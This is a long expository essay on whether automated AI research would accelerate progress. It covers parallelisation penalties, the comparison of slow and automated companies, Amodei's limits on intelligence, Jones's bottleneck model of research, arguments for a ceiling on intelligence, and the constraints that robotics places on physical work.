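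A sufficiently fast mind could also do a group's work by taking each part in turn, without having to explain anything to colleagues. A group's main advantage is that its members know different things and approach problems differently, though one fast mind could also try several approaches one after another.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of AI agents, programs that plan and act by themselves, against single agents. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. A company faces the same choice when deciding whether to run one fast mind or several slow ones.

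The results depended on how easily the work could be divided. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis. Every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent on a planning game in which each move had to fit the earlier ones. Agents had to compress information into short messages, and one agent's mistakes could spread to the rest. Newer AI systems may coordinate better, but they would still have to finish one step before starting the next.

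### How much extra researchers add

Copies face a further problem in research, because they may duplicate each other's work. A factory that doubles its machines and workers can make twice as much of the same product, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that additional researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful work and combine the results. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

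Even in AI research, Trammell argues, a company could not try every idea at once, however many chips it had. One reason is that training an AI model is a long series of calculations, many of which have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more training runs but do not make each one much shorter. The other is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of the same AI system tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. But he expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records.

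Economists usually represent the penalty for adding researchers with an exponent. If the exponent is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their combined effort by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use an exponent of 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* but say they know of no good evidence for it. A commenter on *Slow corporations* mentions 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they have heard of, and believes it comes from studies of software engineering.

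| Exponent | Effect of doubling the researchers | Effect of 50 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times the effort | 15 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |

Davidson and Houlden use the exponent to compare extra copies with extra speed. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that research effort has an elasticity of 0.5, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. The extra speed then makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. The 0.6 penalty also applies to the extra copies, so they make progress only 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast, and the multiple from speed is about twice the multiple from copies.

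The penalty could also grow as the workforce does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that AI researchers do the most easily divided tasks first, so that each further task is harder to divide. In one version, every doubling of the workforce adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then only double the pace, whereas a constant exponent of 0.6 would give a 63-fold increase.

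Trammell thinks the outcome depends on how quickly people and machines improve their methods of dividing and combining research. If the methods improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual predictions of accelerating progress still hold. If they lag somewhat, progress accelerates more slowly. If they lag far enough, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising. He proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and recording when the extra agents start to duplicate work. Until somebody does this on a large scale, any exponent for millions of AI researchers is a guess.

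### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland ask instead what would happen if researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary AI companies that use the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | That of a typical researcher at a leading AI company | A normal mixture | That of the world's 100 best |
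| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp and SlowCorp are hypothetical companies. AutomatedCorp replaces its staff with AI researchers who think and work 50 times as fast as people, while SlowCorp's staff have far less time to think than today's researchers.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less, which would make its progress at least ten times as fast. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar improvement and should help at least as much, with a best guess of about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be hardly any faster, has to explain why extra speed stops helping at just the speed today's researchers work.

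One possible explanation is that AI companies have about the right number of researchers for their chips. They would then be like a farmer with enough water, who would grow much less wheat with too little but gains little from more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this explanation because the computing power that AI researchers use grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and research kept advancing at very different ratios of chips to people.

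Several commenters found this reply unconvincing. One pointed out that larger models also need larger experiments, so the number of experiments at close to full size may hardly have grown. If those experiments limit progress, the growth in computing power is weak evidence of what would happen with many more researchers. Someone suggested in response that an automated company could aim for a smaller model and run many more experiments near that size, though it would give up about four years of algorithmic progress.

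Another commenter noted that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and could not complete a normal training run in a week. Today's methods suit today's balance of people and chips, so SlowCorp would struggle partly because it had no time to adapt. A company that had always worked with so little human labour would already have automated more of its routine work. This objection is strong because the lack of time to adapt makes SlowCorp look worse without giving any reason to think AutomatedCorp would do better. The commenter did not know how much progress a well-adapted SlowCorp would make, so the comparison has no clear answer.

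A third commenter accepted most of the argument but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand AI research groups might each find the same 20 insights. Even a 20-fold speed-up is modest, given that AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-hours as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland had already assumed that adding researchers brings sharply diminishing returns, equivalent to the exponent of 0.3 in the table.

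### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a similar scenario. As in Davidson and Houlden's example, 30 copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, producing 900 times as much mental labour. The copies ran on additional chips, and computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

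The five expected AI progress to speed up. The most cautious thought that three years of progress would take two, and the most optimistic thought that 60 years of progress would take three. Most of them considered experiments the main limit. One said that experiments at AI companies were already waiting in a queue for chips, so faster thinkers would mostly make the queue longer.

They disagreed about how much more could be achieved with the same chips by thinking better. One thought even nearly perfect choices of experiment would be only slightly better than those competent researchers already make. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better judgement about which to run could help enormously. Estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments ranged from 10 per cent to a factor of five.

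Smaller experiments could also save computing power, but some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that had tested the method only on small models might have abandoned it.

Forethought acknowledges that its sample of five people, all reached through the interviewers' own professional contacts, is small and probably optimistic. They were also imagining a situation nobody had experienced. Their answers are more useful for showing what they thought would hold research back than for predicting how fast it would go.

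### What better thinking is worth

In the interviews, the copies were no smarter than the people they replaced. Davidson, who works at Forethought, expects that once AI systems do all AI research, most further progress in AI software will come from smarter researchers, and less from more copies or faster thinking. By then companies would already have so many copies that adding more would help little.

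Davidson and Houlden include quality in their model by converting it into copies. An improvement in ability counts as a doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of researchers would. They estimate that making training twice as efficient is worth about as much as having four times as many copies. Lower running costs account for a factor of about 1.4, and the AI's better work for the remaining 2.8. This supports Davidson's emphasis on quality, but the estimate comes from simple machine-learning experiments, which imply a total of about 3.2, and studies of human productivity, which imply about 5.7.

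The conversion becomes less realistic as ability increases. Suppose either one step up in ability or three times as many researchers would make research 1.5 times as fast. Six steps up in ability would then make it about 11 times as fast, which converts to 729 times as many researchers. But perhaps no number of average researchers could replace someone that capable. Davidson accepts this, but thinks the method still works if each step in ability keeps helping as much as the last.

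Bostrom describes a kind of problem that adding more people might not help to solve. Its parts depend on one another in complicated ways and nobody can check any step separately, so a group cannot solve it piece by piece. It might also require ideas too complex for any human mind. He suggests that some scientific breakthroughs may be of this kind. He also compares the greatest philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", suggesting that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it.

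Nobody knows how many important problems fit this description. The history of independent inventions suggests that other able people could have solved most of the problems humanity has solved. But that history necessarily leaves out the problems that were too hard for everyone, where a quality superintelligence would have the greatest advantage.

Quality matters less in some economists' models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats an AI system's ability separately from the cost of running it. Greater ability raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, but a company can run more AI researchers on its existing chips only if each one costs less to run. In this model, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential progress, because new ideas become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden reach a more optimistic conclusion partly because they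 count one better researcher as several ordinary ones.

They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that AI software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten. To illustrate six years' progress, they describe a company going from 30,000 AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. If research became no harder, their formula implies that having a thousand times as many researchers would make research about eight times as fast, and having them think four times as fast would double its speed. Each researcher would also surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one. They stress that these figures depend heavily on guesswork.

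Bostrom argues that a fast mind, a large group of minds and a better mind could each eventually build the other two, so a machine that is superhuman in only one of these ways might later gain the others. A very fast mind of ordinary ability could study how to make itself more intelligent, but it would still have to wait for experiments to test its ideas.

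## How much more intelligence adds when other inputs are scarce

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing from another pilot, so its marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a task and how soon.

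Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner, so he rejects the view that such a system would add very little. But he does not expect it to transform the world within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run.

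### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, and suggests how it might get round most of them.

| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results | Replace some animal experiments with tests outside the body |
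| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Invent better measuring tools, which help in biology but hardly at all with chaos |
| Human constraints | Regulations and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Improve clinical trials or make them less necessary |
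| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | None |

He expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less over time. In biology, he guesses that such a system would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. Most of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. He doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because researchers would still have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment several times.

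Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A scientist with one famous discovery gets more money, students and equipment for the next, so repeated success is not purely a sign of skill. Amodei also argues that CRISPR could have come much earlier, because biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes. But at first they had found only an unexplained pattern in bacterial DNA. Experiments did not confirm that it belonged to an immune system until 2007, five years before the gene-editing method. A cleverer biologist might have guessed its purpose sooner, but would still have needed experiments to confirm the guess.

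Amodei is more convincing on clinical trials. They are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. The first mRNA vaccines for Covid worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. If AI invented more effective drugs, their trials could be shorter even under today's rules.

Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. One objected on the online forum LessWrong that he imagines systems only slightly smarter than the best people and gives no reason for progress to stop there. Another pointed to a footnote in which he expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks the other limits will make the extra ability matter less. That reader was unpersuaded, arguing that AI could put more thought into removing a single bottleneck than civilisation has ever put into any topic.

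### Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, supplies a formula for how much such limits matter. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, describes research as a large number of tasks, such as designing a study, running an experiment and analysing the results. Progress depends on the output of every task:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

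Here *Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as how long patients with a certain cancer survive, and *r* is the output of a single task. The constant ζ sets the scale. The exponent φ is negative if progress gets harder as it goes on and positive if it gets easier. The bottleneck parameter θ determines how much doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

Suppose a project has two tasks with outputs of 1 and 100. If θ is 1, the formula takes their ordinary average, 50.5. If θ is −1, it takes their harmonic mean, which is just under 2 and would stay below 2 however much the larger output grew. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so low output on any one task limits the output of the whole project.

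In the model, people can do any task and machines can do a share γ of them. The machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, and a laboratory uses one only where it costs less than a person for the same output. The laboratory then divides its budget, *D*, among the tasks in whatever way brings the fastest progress. The result is:

growth rate of Z = ζ × Z^(φ − 1) × D / [γ × m^b + (1 − γ) × h^b]^(1/b)

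A unit of output costs *m* on average when a machine produces it and *h* when a person does. *b* is θ/(θ − 1). Better AI lowers *m*, while wider automation raises γ. Jones's main finding is that these two improvements have very different effects.

### What infinite productivity would add

In his main example, θ is −1, and machines do half of the tasks and take up a third of the budget. A third is realistic if it covers everything other than labour, since labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries.

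A simple example is a project with two tasks, whose output is the harmonic mean of the amounts bought of each. A unit of the machine task costs £1 and a unit of the human task costs £4. With £4.50 to spend, the best plan is to buy 1.5 units of the machine task for £1.50 and 0.75 units of the human task for £3, which gives an output of 1.

Now suppose the machine becomes infinitely productive, so its task costs nothing. The harmonic mean rises to 1.5, which is twice the output of the human task. The laboratory can also spend the £1.50 it saved on the human task, which raises human output by half and the mean to 2.25. However clever the machine is, it can't make this project go more than 2.25 times as fast while a person still has to do the other half.

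The table gives the results for Jones's example. The 50 per cent row applies his formula to a case between two of his own.

| Change | Progress for the same budget |
|---|---|
| All machine tasks become infinitely productive | 2.25 times as fast |
| AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely productive at those | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks but become no more productive | 2.25 times |
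| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The gain in the second row is only 1.44 times because a better AI does not improve the telescopes, centrifuges and buildings that account for the other half of the machine tasks.

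Having machines take over human tasks does far more. When they take over 90 per cent of the tasks, the remaining tenth used to take a fifteenth of the budget (a tenth of two-thirds). The laboratory can now spend its whole budget on that tenth, so progress becomes 15², or 225, times as fast. When machines take over only 25 per cent, the remaining work used to take half the budget, so progress becomes 2², or 4, times as fast.

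The figure of 225 holds only if telescopes and centrifuges also become infinitely productive. If half of the original machine tasks stay as they are, the same formula gives about 18 instead of 225, and 2.25 instead of 4. So even after a laboratory automates nine-tenths of its human work, its equipment could still limit its progress.

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is roughly what the Industrial Revolution did to economic growth. In his example, this is impossible until machines have taken over about half of the human tasks. If they take over 60 per cent, they must also become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 per cent, about ten times. Amodei's country of geniuses would therefore not achieve a tenfold speedup in any field where more than half of the human tasks cannot be done on a computer. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics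 and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

A tenfold gain in some fields would not make the whole economy grow ten times as fast, because slow industries would hold back the total just as slow tasks hold back a project. Jones makes the same point about health, where someone who survives cancer thanks to a new drug can still die of heart disease.

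The initial gain might also fade as the remaining problems become harder. If φ is 0, the growth rate halves every time *Z* doubles, unless research effort increases. A laboratory that suddenly progressed 2.25 times as fast would return to its old growth rate once *Z* had grown 2.25-fold. Jones thinks some fading is likely, because steady progress in computer chips and the wider economy has required more and more researchers.

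Even small gains would be valuable if they lasted. At 1.8 per cent growth a year, productivity rises about 15-fold in 150 years. At 2.6 per cent, which is 1.44 times as fast, it rises nearly 50-fold.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

All of these results depend on θ. The table applies Jones's formulas to other values of θ, with machines still starting at a third of the budget.

| θ | All machine tasks infinitely productive | Also 25% of human tasks automated | Also 90% of human tasks automated |
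|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 3,375 times |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 225 times |
| −3 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 37 times |
| Far below −3 | about 1.5 times | about 2 times | about 15 times |

Jones takes the value of −1 from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, a 2019 study of research teams by Ahmadpoor and Jones. They scored each scientist and inventor by citations to their work, then tested which kind of average of the members' scores best predicted a team's success. Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019) quotes their finding that the less-cited members mattered more, and that a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' scores. If two members score 10 and 90, for example, their ordinary average is 50 but their harmonic mean is 18. The parameter was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields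 they examined, with a median of about −1.

This is good evidence that strong colleagues cannot fully make up for weak ones, but indirect evidence about AI. Jones acknowledges that the study compared people, not machines. Team members also differ from tasks, since a strong scientist can take over work that a weak one does badly. Scientists also choose their partners, so a leading researcher might save her most ambitious ideas for her best colleagues and give a student a safer project. The student would then look like the cause of the lower impact.

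Jones has other reasons to think θ is low. In many projects, a single failure ruins everything, as when one part of a rocket breaks. This shows that θ is no higher than zero, but if θ were −0.1, infinitely productive machines could still make progress about 86 times as fast without taking over any more human tasks.

His evidence from computing is more informative. A computer can now do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has improved far more slowly. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes let scientists see far more than the naked eye can, without a proportional gain in understanding. However, nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, and fast calculation let economists study questions they would never have attempted by hand.

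Estimates for AI research itself are even less certain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers' thinking and computing power. The elasticity is zero if a company needs the two in fixed proportions and above one if each can replace the other fairly easily. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. In the paper's main model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI from accelerating its own development. But in another model, which accounts for the larger experiments that the most advanced systems require, the elasticity is about zero. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether progress requires experiments nearly as large as the most advanced systems.

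*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that could become the bottleneck in AI development. One is human labour, if AI agents can help with only some parts of research. Others are high-quality data and computing power, which companies need separately for experiments, training new models and running the AI researchers. A company could solve one shortage and immediately run into another.

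The share of tasks that only people can do could shrink, however. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, every 1 per cent improvement in AI technology reduces that share by a fixed percentage. If the percentage were 0.5, doubling the technology's level would cut the human-only share by about 29 per cent. In Jones's example with infinitely productive machines, this would double the maximum rate of progress. The ceiling would then keep rising as AI improved, and the speed at which AI learned the last few human tasks would matter most.

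Researchers could measure the share of tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks more directly. Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. The best system in the original 2025 study managed 21 per cent of them, a figure that newer systems have probably passed. Experimenters could improve or worsen the work on some tasks and measure how much the final result changes. Until someone does this in several fields, −1 is a reasonable guess for θ, but figures such as 225 are only illustrations.

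### Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

Jones assumes machine intelligence can increase without limit and finds that other inputs hold back the results. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, thinks intelligence itself may have a limit. In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with a maximum. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

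A motor's efficiency is a similar ratio, and no engineer can double it if the motor already turns 90 per cent of its electricity into motion. Similarly, if people already extract most of the useful information from what they observe, a superhuman mind could not extract ten times as much. Chollet accepts that individuals fall slightly short of the maximum, and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from computers and other tools.

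The last step is doubtful, because people can have access to knowledge without being able to use it. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites a study of researchers who moved away from their own specialities. The further they moved, the less impact their work had, and the penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s, even though the later researchers had far better computers and libraries. One person can master only a shrinking fraction of human knowledge, but an AI system that has read most of it can combine ideas from more fields than any one person understands.

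Jones also cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. He compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors, many of which GNoME has labelled. But somebody still has to make each material and find a use for it.

Even if people are close to the maximum on simple judgements, small improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the number rises to 693, which allows a plan ten times as long. This argument works best where nobody can catch mistakes along the way.

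The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in a passage that Smith quotes, that many real problems have a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. They believe trained people are already close to this limit in many areas, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

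Suppose a candidate really has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent and score 0.21 on average, the best any mind could do. An ordinary forecaster who says 60 per cent is off by ten percentage points but averages 0.22, only 0.01 worse.

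But a probability of 70 per cent usually reflects the limits of what forecasters know, as well as chance. Someone with better information about turnout might correctly raise it to 90 per cent, which would lower the best possible average score to 0.09. AI could therefore remove some of the error that looks irreducible if it could analyse evidence that people do not have time to read. Chaos is a harder limit. If an error in measuring the weather grew tenfold every week, measuring it a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only three weeks.

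In 2025, Smith listed forecasting, along with mathematics and coding, as something AI had become much better at over the previous year. This suggests that better systems can make better forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about how AI compares with trained teams. To refute it, AI would have to beat such teams consistently on the same questions, with both sides answering before the events. If both sides scored nearly the same, it would be hard to tell whether they had reached the limit or were only missing the same information.

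### Copying, practical knowledge and complicated patterns

Smith takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously and had suggested something similar himself. He points out that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like any other fairly clever person when choosing a restaurant. But Smith gives three reasons why AI could be enormously valuable even if it never became much smarter than people.

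The most obvious difference between AI systems and people is that AI systems can be copied. A company can run more of them by building more data centres, whereas nobody knows how to raise the birth rate much. In Jones's model, this makes the machines' tasks cheaper without changing which tasks they can do. Millions of copies would therefore help a lot with work that AI can do from start to finish, but much less with work where a person still has to do an important part.

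Smith's next reason is that AI could learn practical knowledge that people find hard to write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for machines that make computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith thinks nobody at Zeiss knows exactly how the company makes them so smooth, because the skill consists of many small tricks that different employees use without always noticing. He imagines employees wearing cameras and sensors while AI looks for patterns in their work, suggests small changes and learns from the results.

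If this worked, it could help more than copying, because it would turn some human tasks into machine tasks. It would also give AI some of the workshop skill that Watt needed from Wilkinson. But a recording shows what someone did, not always why. A commenter on Noahpinion hoped that AI could help in this way but called the idea speculative. The factory would still have to make and test each new mirror.

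Smith's last reason is that AI may find "cloud laws", his term for patterns too complicated for anyone to understand. Language is his main example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer talk like a person and made little progress. AI models then learned to do it from examples, although nobody can fully explain how. Smith wonders whether economies, turbulent air and the hot gases in fusion reactors also follow patterns that a machine could use without being able to teach them to people.

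Language may be an unusually good case because people had already written an enormous number of examples, while there is far less data on fusion reactors or financial crises. The same commenter noted that engineers already control many machines without knowing all the laws behind them, by measuring how far a machine is from its target and correcting it quickly. AI has helped with fusion reactors, but the commenter thought the benefits so far were marginal. Some problems could also be truly chaotic, with no pattern to find.

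Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, thinks intelligence mainly fills the gaps between known facts. It does this extremely well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but it does not produce new facts about the world. If he is right, good measurements will become more valuable as intelligence becomes more abundant.

### Brilliant mathematics and ordinary growth

The evidence from 2026 fits this contrast. According to Smith, an AI model had recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and AI had also answered an important open question in quantum cryptography. Tao used AI to help understand the disproof. Yet Smith describes productivity growth as decent but nothing amazing, and sees no significant disruption to employment. Most people use AI every day but still live and work much as they did before.

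Jones's model predicts that mathematics would be among the first fields to change. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a proof can often be checked without waiting for events in the outside world. But mathematics is a small part of most other work. If a set of tasks takes up 1 per cent of a project's budget, making them infinitely productive speeds up the project by only about 2 per cent when θ is −1. People also still have to decide which problems are worth solving, and Smith expects them to want to understand the answers.

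Weak growth might reflect delay. A proof from 2026 cannot have changed many products yet, and factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In Soft Machines' *Productivity and artificial intelligence*, the physicist Richard Jones compares this with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He also describes a more pessimistic explanation, which he associates with the economist Robert Gordon. On that view, even AI is less important economically than earlier inventions such as electricity and antibiotics, and growth may stay slow however long we wait.

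Bottlenecks can explain slow growth even among people who already use AI heavily. In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, Fletcher writes from his own experience as a researcher that AI moves bottlenecks as well as speeding up work. Suppose a research group used to draft 10 analyses a month and check them all. With AI it drafts 50 but has time to check only 12. The group produces five times as many drafts but only 20 per cent more finished work, and 38 unchecked analyses pile up every month.

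EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* predicts that barriers to putting ideas into practice will remain even if AI produces many more ideas. For example, a better power station design adds nothing to output until someone gets permission, raises the money and builds the station.

Delay and bottlenecks probably both contribute, and economists cannot separate their effects using total productivity figures. Because of delay, most companies use AI for less than the newest systems can do. That gap should shrink as companies reorganise, even if AI stops improving. But a company with a bottleneck can reorganise completely and still gain little, and growth will not speed up until machines take over the remaining tasks or people find a way to do without them. To tell which matters more, economists could follow companies that adopted AI early and compare how much they draft with how much they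 finish. Delay was the main problem if finished work catches up while the AI stays the same, but there is a bottleneck if drafts keep piling up in front of the same few people.

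## Physical work once thinking is cheap

An AI system may diagnose a broken boiler in seconds, but someone still has to fit the new part. If thinking becomes almost free, physical work could limit output in much of the economy, and a better body might then be worth more than a better mind.

### When planning is free and building is not

Suppose 100 people in a town make their living from house extensions. Each extension takes one person a month to plan and another a month to build, and anyone can do either job. With 50 planners and 50 builders, the town gets 50 extensions a month. Customers pay £6,000 for each one, not counting materials, so everyone earns £3,000 a month. AI then starts doing the planning for free, and all the planners become builders.

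| | Extensions a month before AI | Extensions a month after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 50 | 100 |
| People plan twice as fast | 67 | 100 |
| People build twice as fast | 67 | 200 |

Before AI, faster planning and faster building were equally valuable. Afterwards faster planning adds nothing, while faster building doubles the total.

Pay depends on whether the planners can become builders. If none of them can, the town still gets 50 extensions and customers still pay £6,000 for each, but the builders now keep all the money, so their pay doubles and the planners earn nothing. If all the planners switch, there are twice as many extensions to sell and the price has to fall. At £4,000 each, everyone would earn £4,000, a third more than before.

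Better thinking could still help by reducing the physical work needed. If a cleverer design cut the building work by a quarter, the 100 builders would finish 133 extensions a month instead of 100. The builders would lose their advantage if a robot could do the same work for £1,000 a month. Their pay would fall towards that amount, and bricks, land or planning permission would probably then limit how many extensions get built.

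### Why strong, fast robots still do so little

The builders in this example are scarce because few people have their skill. Cranes and power tools already supply the force. Robots also have plenty of force and speed. The Indian Express' *From dance floor to war* reports that some humanoid robots ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt at games in China in August 2026. But the robots remain unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

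The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test as well as an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution, which had improved animals' senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had had very little time to improve abstract reasoning. People find reasoning hard because they are not very good at it, which makes it easier for a machine to match them.

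To pick up a wet glass, a person has to find its edges among other objects, guess its weight and tighten their grip as soon as it slips. People do this without noticing how, so they can't write down rules for a robot to follow.

Evolution is only part of the explanation, because running is also ancient and robots now do it well. Robots also have too few examples to learn from. AI systems learned to write from an enormous amount of text, but hardly anyone has recorded what hands do and feel. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, training a general-purpose robot model typically takes tens of millions of hours of real interaction data, and only about 500,000 hours are available.

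The missing capacity could be bodily or mental. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times, quotes the head of a Chinese robotics company as saying "the robots' IQ is too low". Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese hardware was excellent but the robots lacked the intelligence for general work.

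Putting a person in control of a robot can test whether its body is good enough. If the robot then works well, it is. Reuters visited a training centre in southern China where people control robots with headsets and handheld controllers to produce training data. An experienced trainer gets about one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice may get one in 300. A lack of human-level intelligence cannot explain these failures, because a human is making the decisions, so the robots' hands and the controls must be part of the cause. However, a movement may have to be unusually neat to be usable as training data, and the large gap between novices and experienced trainers shows that skill matters even with the same body.

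Robots therefore seem to need both better hands, with a finer sense of touch, and better control of them. Control is mental in that a person's brain does it, but it is not the learning and reasoning that intelligence tests measure, so a brilliant reasoner could still be clumsy. Superhuman reasoning would help mainly in designing better hands and better ways to train robots to use them.

### What factory robots did to output and jobs

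Ordinary industrial robots avoid most of these problems because engineers arrange the factory around them. A welding arm does not need to search for a car door, because the door always arrives in the same position. In this setting, a machine with great strength, speed and precision can be useful with very little intelligence.

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) studied the effects of robots in 17 developed countries between 1993 and 2007. The data covered 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing, according to an earlier summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015). Simply comparing industries could have been misleading, because an industry that is already doing well may buy more robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore used differences in the tasks each industry involved. An industry with a lot of welding, for example, had more reason to adopt robots than one with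 little work that robots could do.

Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity. Over 14 years, that makes output per hour about 5 per cent higher. The annual gain is close to the 0.41 points that Crafts estimated for steam at its peak, although the methods are too different for a strict comparison. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total hours worked, but in a summary of the 2015 version of their paper, they reported some evidence that robots reduced the employment of low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled ones.

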